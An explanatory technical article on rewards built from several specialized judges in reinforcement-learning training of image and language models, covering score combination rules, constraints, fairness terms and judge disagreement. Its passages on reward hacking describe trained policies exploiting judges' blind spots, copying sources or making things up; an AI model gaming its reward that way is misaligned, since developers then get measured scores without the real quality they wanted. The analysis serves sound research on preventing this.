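# Composite Rewards That Send Each Quality to a Different Specialized Evaluator

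## How a reward made of several specialized judges works

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an output, and a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of chatbots and image generators use this method late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text or pictures. No program can compute whether an answer is helpful or a picture is good, so the reward has to come from a stand-in for human judgement. Developers can use one evaluator to score the whole output, or they can divide quality into dimensions such as safety, fidelity to the request, aesthetics and fairness, score each with its own evaluator, and combine the scores into a single composite reward.

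### What counts as a judge

A judge here is anything that scores outputs. The best-known kind is the reward model, a neural network that learns from human choices. People pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the network is trained to give the chosen output the higher score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output *a* to output *b* is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the network's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

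Labels on single examples are sometimes more convenient training data than pairs. For safety, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained their image judge on pictures labeled "safe" or "unsafe", which makes it a classifier. A prompted judge needs no special training. The developer gives written instructions to a general-purpose language model, or to a vision-language model that also takes images, and reads the score from its reply. The simplest judge is a fixed rule, such as checking a mathematical answer against the answer key.

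### From scores to training updates

A raw score of 6.2 tells the training algorithm little until it has something to compare it with. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dropped that network and used other attempts at the same prompt for comparison. The policy samples a group of G outputs (64 per question in that work), the judge scores them all, and each output receives an advantage:

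$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage is the output's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. Because the advantage is relative, if all outputs in a group score the same, the policy learns nothing from them, however good or bad they are.

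*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a model that generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates sentences. For diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, it uses a different optimizer, DiffusionNFT, but builds the reward in the same way.

### One request, four judges

Suppose a user asks for "a doctor holding a sign that reads OPEN", and the policy generates four candidate images. Each image goes to four judges along with the prompt.

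A safety classifier returns the probability that the image is acceptable. A vision-language model checks whether the image contains the requested doctor and sign, and whether the sign reads OPEN. Feng and colleagues do this check with a rubric of ten written criteria for each prompt. Their judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is the share that the image satisfies. An aesthetic scorer, trained on preferences, rates how attractive the image is. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which presents an image generator, builds its aesthetic scorer in two stages. It first trains a model to compare pairs of images, then uses the results of comparing each image with many others to train a faster model that scores one image at a time.

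The fairness check differs from the other judges because fairness is a property of the distribution of outputs, not of any single image, as *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each image relative to the others in its group. Classifiers label the perceived gender, age and race of the person in each image. For a two-way attribute, an image in a category with N_k of the group's N images earns roughly log((N − N_k)/N_k), which is positive for the rarer category and negative for the more common one. If three of four images of doctors are labeled as men and one as a woman, the images of men score −1.10 each and the image of the woman scores +1.10.

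With invented numbers, and equal weights for all four judges, the calculation runs as follows.

| Image | Safety (0 to 1) | Fidelity (0 to 1) | Aesthetics (1 to 10) | Fairness | Raw sum | Sum on a common scale | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1.10 | 5.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.8 | 5.5 | −1.10 | 6.18 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.4 | 7.0 | −1.10 | 6.80 | −2.39 | −1.38 |
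| D | 0.98 | 0.6 | 6.5 | +1.10 | 9.18 | 2.49 | 1.44 |

Image C is pretty, probably unsafe, and a poor match for the request. Simple addition still ranks it second, because the aesthetic scores span two points and the safety scores span less than half a point. Applying the GRPO step to each judge separately puts the scores on a common scale. This means subtracting the judge's mean for the group from each score and dividing by the judge's standard deviation before adding the scores together. C then ranks last by a wide margin. Applying the same formula to the sums gives the advantages, and the update moves the policy towards images like D and away from images like C.

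D has the highest total even though its content matches the request less well than A's or B's, and most of that total comes from the fairness term. Whether that is the right outcome depends on how much weight the developers want each dimension to have and whether they want to add the scores at all. They could instead use a gate that withholds the reward from any image that fails the safety check.

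Real composites tend to be narrower than this example. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) rewards a finished image by adding weighted scores for aesthetics and prompt match, then subtracting a weighted score for unsafe content. The policy is a small network that steers a frozen generator while it runs. *WeLM-Image* uses four separately trained vision-language judges, for prompt match, aesthetics, rendered text and visual naturalness, and normalizes each judge's scores within the group before combining them. Neither reward has a fairness term, and *WeLM-Image* handles explicit content by filtering the training data.

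### Two things called routing

The word "routing" has two meanings in this literature. The example above uses routing by dimension, in which every image goes to every judge, but the classifier assesses safety and the aesthetic scorer assesses beauty. In routing by prompt, the type of request determines which judges count, or how much. A mathematics question might go to an answer checker and a request for advice to a model of human preferences, as in the "mixture of judges" that researchers at Meta built for chat models.

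*WeLM-Image* splits the dimensions among four judges and weights them according to a label on each prompt. For example, rendered text gets more weight for typography prompts, while aesthetics and signs of deformed anatomy get more for portraits. For image editing, the team trains a separate branch with a different reward, in which one vision-language evaluator scores three dimensions from a checklist. A composite reward can therefore use a single model, and Feng and colleagues likewise prompt one model to score all ten criteria. Results from such single-model systems are evidence about scoring dimensions separately, but much weaker evidence about whether separate judges are worth having.

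### Complementary and redundant judges

Judges are complementary when they score different dimensions of the same output and redundant when they score the same dimension. Han and Lee's reward uses both kinds. Its aesthetic, safety and prompt-match scores are complementary, but the safety score is a weighted average of two redundant checkers, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, which both estimate how unsafe the image is.

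Disagreement between evaluators is a natural candidate for a measure of uncertainty only when they judge the same quality. If two safety checkers give the same image scores of 0.1 and 0.9, either at least one of them is badly off or the image is a hard case, and both are reasons to trust the average less. An image that scores high on beauty and low on safety, however, may be both beautiful and unsafe, in which case both scores are correct.

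In practice, the distinction between redundant and complementary judges is blurry. Han and Lee call their two checkers complementary, with some reason, since NudeNet detects nudity while a general moderation service also covers violence. The two could disagree about a bloody image of fully clothed people even if each was right about what it was built to detect. Before treating disagreement between redundant judges as a sign of uncertainty, researchers have to establish that the judges use the same definition of what they score.

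### Origins, 2022 to 2023

The idea took shape in language models. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), used a preference model for overall response quality and a rule model that estimated whether the agent had broken any of 23 written rules, such as a ban on threats. A single network covered all the rules by taking the rule's text as part of its input. The team normalized the two models' outputs by a running mean and standard deviation, then added them. Training on the preference model alone made answers more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule score reduced violations. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) then trained three separate reward models for long answers to questions, covering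 relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. In the same year, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used two, for helpfulness and safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever the prompt was tagged for risky content or the safety score fell below 0.15.

### Why split the reward, and what it costs

The main argument for splitting a reward among specialized judges is that narrow questions are easier to answer well, both for people and for the models that learn from them. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often about specific errors than about which of two long answers was better overall. Their completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, against 57.2% for a model of overall preference. These figures suggest that completeness can be judged more consistently than overall quality. They come from different tasks, however, so they do not show that the completeness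 model is better at evaluating answers.

*Llama 2* offers a more direct comparison, because its developers ran both reward models on both test sets. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The developers suspect that the two goals conflict and confuse a model that has to learn both. That explanation is plausible, but the gap on safety comparisons is too small to be strong evidence, and an earlier Anthropic study provides a counterexample. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did worse than chance on the other, but a single model trained on both kinds of data learned both well.

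Separate scores are also easier to interpret and adjust. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model from the reward, answers grew about three quarters longer and the policy began copying whole stretches of its source passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly and made things up. These removals showed what each model had been preventing. Separate scores also made it possible to change the weight on relevance alone, which is impossible with a single overall score. Halving that weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer, more factual and more complete.

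Using separate judges also makes a reward easier to repair. *WeLM-Image* found that open vision-language models were poor at spotting malformed characters, especially Chinese ones, and trained a dedicated detector for missing strokes and distorted glyphs. This didn't require changing the aesthetic scorer or collecting new judgements of overall quality.

Feng and colleagues object that several specialist models take a lot of computing to run and are hard to extend to new qualities, and that someone has to calibrate and reweight their scores. How much the extra computing matters depends on the judges. Wu and colleagues measured only about 1% more training time with three small reward models, but Han and Lee found repeated calls to their safety checkers during image generation so slow that they trained a faster substitute to imitate them. Sharing parts between judges also helps. Zhou and colleagues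 keep one base model and swap in a small adapter for each dimension. The calibration work is harder to reduce through engineering, as the table of doctors shows even with only four images.

The more worrying problem is that each added judge gives the policy something else to exploit. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to track. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used judges of aesthetics, human preference and match with the prompt, and found that each induced its own bias in the trained generator. All of them also failed to penalize structural artifacts, meaning visibly broken parts of the picture, so adding their scores together would not correct this failure.

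Because of such gaps, the opposing view holds that one judge should look at the whole output, as people do when they see a picture. An image can contain every requested object and be attractive and harmless, and still be wrong because the shadows fall in two directions or because a condolence card has the mood of a birthday party. The fault lies in how the parts fit together, and a judge that scores only one aspect may miss it. Developers can add a judge for the missing quality once someone notices the problem. *WeLM-Image*'s naturalness judge, for example, looks for implausible lighting and incoherent detail.

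This objection is serious, but it holds only if a holistic judge detects incoherence in practice. The models of general human preference in the reward-hacking study missed the broken structures too. Wu and colleagues asked annotators for an overall verdict on two policies, one trained on their three specialized judges and one trained on overall preference. The annotators favoured the first in 30.5% of cases and the second in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. On a sample of 200 questions, that lead of twelve answers is too small to settle the matter, but the policy trained on overall preference had no advantage even on overall verdicts, the measure that should have suited it best.

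## Theory: the rules for combining scores

Once the judges have scored an output, the developers need a rule to combine the scores into one number, which researchers in multi-objective optimization call a scalarization function. The weighted sum is by far the most popular, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with an uncertain model of the world. Other rules limit how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, and the choice of rule can determine which outputs training favours.

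### Five rules, three images

Suppose a policy generates three images for one prompt, and three judges score each image from 0 to 1, one on safety, one on fidelity and one on aesthetics. Image A scores (0.95, 0.60, 0.60), so it is very safe but otherwise mediocre. Image B, at (0.55, 0.90, 0.95), is accurate and beautiful but doubtful on safety. Image C, at (0.90, 0.95, 0.30), is safe and accurate but ugly.

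| Rule | Calculation | A | B | C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Add the scores, with equal weights | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.15 | B |
| Product | Multiply the scores | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.257 | B |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |
| Gate | Zero if safety is below 0.8, otherwise fidelity plus aesthetics | 1.20 | 0 | 1.25 | C |
| Constraint | Maximize fidelity plus aesthetics while average safety is at least 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.25 | A mixture of A and B |

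In a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, the weights determine how large a gain in one score must be to offset a loss in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in beauty offsets a loss of 0.1 in safety, whether the image is nearly perfect or plainly unsafe. Raising the weight on safety increases the gain in beauty needed to offset the same loss. B scores higher than A until safety has 1.625 times the weight of each of the other dimensions, and beyond that point A scores higher.

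Multiplying scores makes a low score harder to offset than adding them does, but only a score of zero makes it impossible. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, so B's other strengths can still make up for its safety score of 0.55. Chen and colleagues did not want diversity in one respect to offset its absence in another, so their fairness index uses a geometric mean, which is a product brought back to the original scale. The image generator SDXL scores 0.82 for diversity on neutral prompts but only 0.29 near its worst on prompts with loaded words such as "aggressive" or "professional". The geometric mean of the two is 0.48, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average. For their training reward, however, they used a weighted sum of gender, age and race terms.

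Taking the minimum prevents a high score from compensating for a low one. This rule picks A, because A's lowest score is higher than those of the other two images. The drawback is that only the lowest score counts, so an image at (0.60, 0.95, 0.95) would only tie with A.

A gate prevents compensation for a score below its threshold and ignores differences above it. B gets no reward, and A's small lead over C on safety has no effect. The exact threshold matters because the cutoff is abrupt. An image at 0.79 loses its whole reward while one at 0.81 keeps it, even if the judge cannot reliably distinguish the two. A gate can also stop learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that if almost no output passes, the policy never receives the rewards behind the gate. *SafeCap* (2026), which trains vision-language models to respond safely,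 combines a hard gate on response format with a gentler discount for risk. Each extra point of risk multiplies the credit for usefulness by a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, two points of risk leave a quarter of the credit.

The constraint rule needs a longer explanation, which follows. Some developers also subtract a penalty when judges disagree, which they can do with any of the five rules.

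### Scales come before weights

The example works only because all three judges use the same scale. Suppose the fidelity judge reports percentages instead, so its scores become 60, 90 and 95, and the weights stay equal. The sums are now 61.6 for A, 91.5 for B and 96.2 for C, so C wins. Changing the unit has the same effect as multiplying the weight on fidelity by 100. Saying "we weighted safety and beauty equally" therefore means little unless the developers also say what one point of each score represents.

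The minimum is just as sensitive to a change of unit. If the aesthetic judge scores out of 10, C's 0.30 becomes 3.0, its weakest score is now 0.90 for safety, and C replaces A as the image with the highest minimum. Changing a unit doesn't alter the ranking under a product, because every image's total changes by the same factor, but the ranking does depend on where zero lies. In a constraint, the multiplier adjusts to the unit of the constrained score, as long as the developers restate the threshold in the same unit.

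Putting every judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 is not always enough, because a judge whose scores spread widely still outweighs the others, as in the example of the doctors. Developers therefore often normalize the spread as well, as *SafeCap* does for each part of its reward. GRPO's own normalization then changes the effective weights again from one group to the next.

Scores from reward models pose a further problem because they have no natural zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply one by choosing a reference output for each prompt. They transform each score as

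$$u_i = \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a person would prefer the output to the reference on dimension *i*. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of the transformed scores measures the chance that the output is good on every dimension.

In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and the other has chances of 45% and 99%. Raw reward-model scores add up to the same total for both, because going from 90% to 99% adds as many points as dropping from 90% to 45% removes. The transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

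The interpretation assumes that, for a given prompt and output, whether people judge the output good on one dimension is independent of how they judge it on another. It also depends on the reference used for each dimension. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal is too low a bar for helpfulness, so there they used an estimate of the score that would beat 85% of the starting model's own answers. The choice of references also affects how much weight each dimension gets, because the transformed score levels off once an output is much better than its reference.

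### What no choice of weights can select

Even with perfect scales, there can be a balanced output that no weighted sum ranks first. For example, three possible outputs might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two dimensions with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. Their totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is at least 0.5 for any *w*, so one of the extreme outputs always beats the balanced one.

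The balanced output is still a legitimate choice. It is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. It would score highest under both the minimum and the product, because the extremes score zero under each.

A developer who tunes weights on a problem like this will see the result jump from one extreme to the other as *w* passes 0.5. Finer tuning will not help, even though a compromise exists. In a GRPO group with one output of each kind and equal weights, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so training pushes down only the balanced output. If that output had scored (0.6, 0.6), any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. A weighted sum can single out a compromise only if the compromise's scores lie beyond the straight line that joins the extremes.

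*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal policies when policies must be deterministic, but can reach all of them when policies may act at random, as generators do. For example, a policy that scores (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both dimensions.

That reply is sufficient only if people care about the average. If the dimensions are safety and fidelity, the mixed policy gives half its users an unsafe picture and the other half a useless one, so nobody receives the balanced image. The weights also don't control the mixture well, because at *w* = 0.5 every mixture of the two extremes gets the same total, as Qiu and colleagues point out for a similar pair of options.

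They recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, a relative of the minimum. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each dimension, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimizes the largest result. Varying the weights can reach every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not policies may act at random. But their analysis applies the rule to a policy's average scores. A minimum applied to each output favours (0.4, 0.4), while a minimum applied to averages favours the half-and-half mixture, which scores 0.5. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general version of this for long-run average costs. Under any rule that always rewards an improvement on one dimension, the best policy can be a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. Developers who want each output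 to be balanced therefore have to combine its scores before averaging across outputs.

It is less clear how often the blind spot causes trouble in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains one network to edit others so that they meet requirements such as lower bias, compared weighted sums with a method without the blind spot. On a bias task using census data, the two found similar trade-offs, though the weighted sum needed many more settings to cover them. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several objectives, a smoothed Tchebycheff rule worked better than weighted sums on balanced options of this kind, but still had difficulty when the set of good trade-offs had gaps.

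### Constraints that set their own weights

Maximization under constraints spares developers from guessing a price for safety. They decide which dimensions to maximize and set a floor for the average score on each of the others. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, then serves as a weight that changes during training. For a safety floor of 0.8, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - \eta(\bar r_{\text{safety}} - 0.8)\bigr)$$

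where $\bar r_{\text{safety}}$ is the average safety score of the policy's current outputs and η sets the step size. While the average is below 0.8, λ rises and safety counts for more in the reward. Once the average is above 0.8, λ falls, eventually to zero if the policy stays safe without the pressure. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) splits the work of a single frozen judge in this way. An image's similarity to descriptions of desirable states adds to the reward, and its similarity to descriptions of undesirable states drives the multiplier.

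The floor applies to the average, so outputs above it can offset outputs below it. If the policy could produce only A, B and C, it would do best by producing A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5% of the time. Average safety would be exactly 0.80, and fidelity plus aesthetics would average 1.44, more than A or C alone. But three in eight images would still score only 0.55 on safety. Developers who consider 0.55 unacceptable in any image need a gate, whether or not they also use a constraint.

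The example also shows why this kind of training can be unstable. B has the highest reward when λ is below 1.625, and A does when λ is above it. A policy that quickly switches to the image with the highest reward will make only B until λ rises past 1.625, then only A until λ falls back below it, and so on. The policy's average over time may be close to the right mixture, but developers deploy the policy they have when training stops, which may make only A or only B.

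Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this problem in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They show that in a simple game where one player maximizes a quantity and the other minimizes it, ordinary simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution. Their remedy is to have each player respond to a prediction of the other's next move. In the version they implemented, the multiplier's update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous gradient, which damps the swings.

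Li and colleagues prove that the distance between the current policy and the best permitted one, together with the error in the multipliers, shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor per round. The guarantee holds for the last policy, not just the average. It requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with room to spare, that all rewards be bounded, and that the reference model assign every possible output a nonzero probability. It also assumes that each update finds the exact optimum over all possible probability distributions, which no neural network can do. For policies with trainable parameters, they add assumptions about how smoothly the policy responds to its parameters and how large the error in each update can be. The policy is then guaranteed only to converge near the solution, at a distance that depends on those errors.

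Their experiment offers modest support. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The predictive version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary method on both helpfulness and safety. However, the same two reward models supplied both the training signal and the final scores. The program also applied the prediction only to the multiplier, whereas the theorem covers predictions on both sides. The theorem doesn't establish whether a high safety score means that an output is safe.

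### Fairness across a set of images

All five rules assume that each image has its own score on every dimension, but fairness is often a property of the whole set, as with the doctors. Suppose the policy generates eight images of surgeons, seven of men and one of a woman, and the developers want half of each. A squared penalty on the set is (7/8 − 1/2)², or 0.141.

To score individual images, the developers can recalculate the penalty with each one left out. Without one of the men, the share of men is 6/7 and the penalty falls to 0.128. Without the woman, the share is 1 and the penalty rises to 0.25. Each man's image therefore contributes −0.013 to the set's fairness, and the woman's contributes +0.109. The policy can learn from these contributions as it would from any other score. Because some are negative, they work much better in a weighted sum than in a product, where a negative fairness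 term would give a more beautiful image a lower reward.

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes training Stable Diffusion 2 at Pinterest with a set-level reward. For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, a classifier sorted the people in them into four skin-tone groups, and the reward fell as the proportions moved away from a quarter each. All 16 images received the same reward, so it did not identify which images had made the proportions more or less equal. Even so, the gap between the actual and equal proportions on new occupation prompts fell from 0.556 to 0.453.

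MultiMaxPO, the method in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, gives more precise credit. It takes the best score in the set for each category, adds these maxima, and rewards each image for how much it raises the sum. A second clear example of a category therefore adds little. The method must take the maxima before adding, because if each image's category scores add up to 1, summing them first gives every image the same total and the policy learns nothing.

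The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five perceived-race categories and measured balance on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Measured with FairFace, a held-out classifier, the original model scored 0.494, a version trained with a counting rule like that of Chen and colleagues scored 0.561, and MultiMaxPO scored 0.771. Image-quality scores did not fall. But these figures pool all the prompts, so a model can score well while showing mostly one group for judges and another for nurses. With MultiMaxPO, all five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-image sets for single prompts, compared with 9% for the original model and 86% for a generator with equal shares.

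No combination rule can determine which target or demographic categories to use, and the choice of target is contested. Developers could aim for equal shares, the make-up of the profession, or the make-up of the population where the user lives. If the target were seven men in eight, the set of surgeons above would incur no penalty. The MultiMaxPO researchers acknowledge that equal shares suit prompts that leave appearance open, such as occupations, but not prompts whose context implies a particular group. Chen and colleagues note that their reward can use other targets, and that any fixed list of demographic categories simplifies the people it describes.

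### When a dimension has no judge

Every rule so far assumes that each important dimension has a judge. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when some don't. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, but the reward includes only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so improving some attributes eventually requires reducing others.

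They prove that if optimization settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and get more reward. The theorem covers any continuous reward that rises with each mentioned attribute, such as a weighted sum. The argument also applies when the reward is the minimum of the mentioned scores, since the freed resources can raise all of them a little.

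Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts with 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20, and is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum is about 7.1 on each rewarded attribute and zero on the others. The measured reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

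Under the paper's main theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if three conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall very low, and optimization must continue until the reward reaches its limit.

An image generator without a fairness judge only partly meets these conditions. Its fairness cannot fall without limit, because the worst case is a set in which everyone belongs to one group. Training also stops well short of the optimum, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits optimization further. Most importantly, dimensions don't always compete. A policy that learns to draw the requested objects properly may produce more attractive pictures as a result.

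The Pinterest experiment provides a test, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each reward and measured every model on all three dimensions. The three judges were a reward model for human preference, an object detector for whether the requested objects appear, and the skin-tone classifier.

| Trained on | Preference (higher is better) | Requested objects (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
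|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Preference only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Objects only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Four of the six results on unrewarded dimensions got worse, one only slightly, and two improved. Training on preference alone made skin tones markedly less varied, as the theorem would predict, but the table doesn't suggest a general collapse. Training on all three rewards improved every dimension over the original model, though scores were somewhat below the best result on each. That run gave each task its own prompts and its own judge, so it supports rewarding all the dimensions rather than any particular rule for adding up scores on the same image. *GARDO* (2025) reports a clearer case of damage, in which rewarding a generator only for rendering text correctly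 made it do so but lowered its image quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the optimizer could hold the unmentioned attributes constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward would be a real gain. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is a crude version of this, since it discourages all change, including changes that nobody minds. The other remedy is to revise the reward as training proceeds, always including the attributes that people currently care about most. They prove that each stage then brings an improvement, provided that the optimizer wastes no resources and people revise the reward before the policy has moved too far. A developer with no fairness judge in the reward would therefore still measure fairness at regular intervals, and add a judge or stop the run if fairness starts to decline.

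## Theory: what disagreement between judges can reveal

When redundant judges, which all score the same quality, disagree about an output, some developers already trust their average less in training. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, describes a method that drops an output from the update when two judges strongly disagree about it. Whether this is wise depends on the kind of mistakes judges make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) worked out the theory in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

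### Shared and individual errors

Suppose the developers have put all the judges on a common scale. For a given prompt, judge *j*'s score for an output is

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here *q* is the true quality of the output, $b_j$ is an offset for how lenient the judge is on that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies from output to output.

A judge's offset does little harm in training because it is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But it can inflate disagreement between judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian exam. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet all twelve tracked human scores about equally well. Two such judges can score every essay differently and still rank the essays in much the same order. Anyone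 using disagreement should therefore first subtract each judge's average for the prompt. A single correction for all prompts may not be enough, because a judge can be strict about portraits and lenient about landscapes.

The error is the part that matters. In the simplest version of the model, it has two components:

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

The shared error *c* is the same for every judge on the panel, and the individual error $u_j$ belongs to one judge. Four aesthetic judges might all overrate glossy images, for instance, while one of them also underrates line drawings. If the components are independent and the individual errors all have the same variance, then for a panel of *J* judges

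$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The left-hand formula gives the error variance of the average score. Averaging shrinks the individual part but not the shared part. In the right-hand formula, *D* is disagreement, the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error doesn't appear in this formula, because it moves every score and the mean by the same amount.

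Two panels of four judges show how far apart the two quantities can be.

| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Judges with a shared error | 1 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

The judges with a shared error disagree 25 times less, but their panel is riskier because its average has four times the error variance. Doubling both panels to eight judges would cut the independent panel's error variance to 0.125 but the other's only to 1.005.

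Any set of errors is the sum of a part that shifts all the scores equally and a part that only spreads them out, and disagreement measures only the second part. For example, if four judges score one output with errors of +1, +1, +1 and +1, the average moves by 1 and disagreement stays at zero. If their errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average doesn't change and disagreement rises to 1.

Disagreement is still useful if the developers know that the judges share no error. In that case, dividing the disagreement by *J* − 1 gives the error variance of the average, which is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 for the independent panel. For the panel with a shared error, the same division gives 0.01, about a hundredth of the true variance.

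Even then, the calculation describes a panel's reliability over many outputs. For disagreement to flag a particular output as doubtful, individual errors have to be larger on some outputs than on others, as they might be for ambiguous images. If every output were equally hard to judge and the errors followed a normal distribution, the disagreement about an output would be unrelated to the error in its average score, which is a standard property of the normal distribution. Dropping high-disagreement outputs would then discard accurate and inaccurate scores alike.

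Researchers often express the same arithmetic as an effective panel size. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, *J* judges are worth *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies this formula to persistent biases in any group of evaluators, human or machine. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. The random variation in their average falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the score becomes much steadier but not much more accurate. Real panels fall between this example and full independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten language-model judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

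### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic, whether disagreement or something cleverer, can pick out the judges' shared error unless the developers bring in outside evidence or make further assumptions. To see why, suppose all four judges give the first of two images 7 and the second 5. At least three situations would produce these scores.

| Situation | True quality of image 1 | True quality of image 2 | Error of every judge |
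|---|---|---|---|
| The judges are right | 7 | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| The images are equally good | 6 | 6 | +1 and −1 |
| The ranking is backwards | 5 | 7 | +2 and −2 |

The scores are identical in all three rows, so anything the developers calculate from them, whether an average, a correlation or the output of a statistical model, is identical too. The developers therefore can't use the scores alone to work out which row describes their situation, yet in the third, training would push the policy towards the worse image.

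The general proof has the same structure. It uses any quantity *h* that varies from output to output and averages zero for the prompt. Adding *h* to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores and the disagreement unchanged, but changes the shared error by *h*. Since *h* could be almost anything, the scores place no limit on how large the shared error is. Adding judges with the same blind spot doesn't help. A judge without it would create at least some disagreement, although the scores would not show which judge was right.

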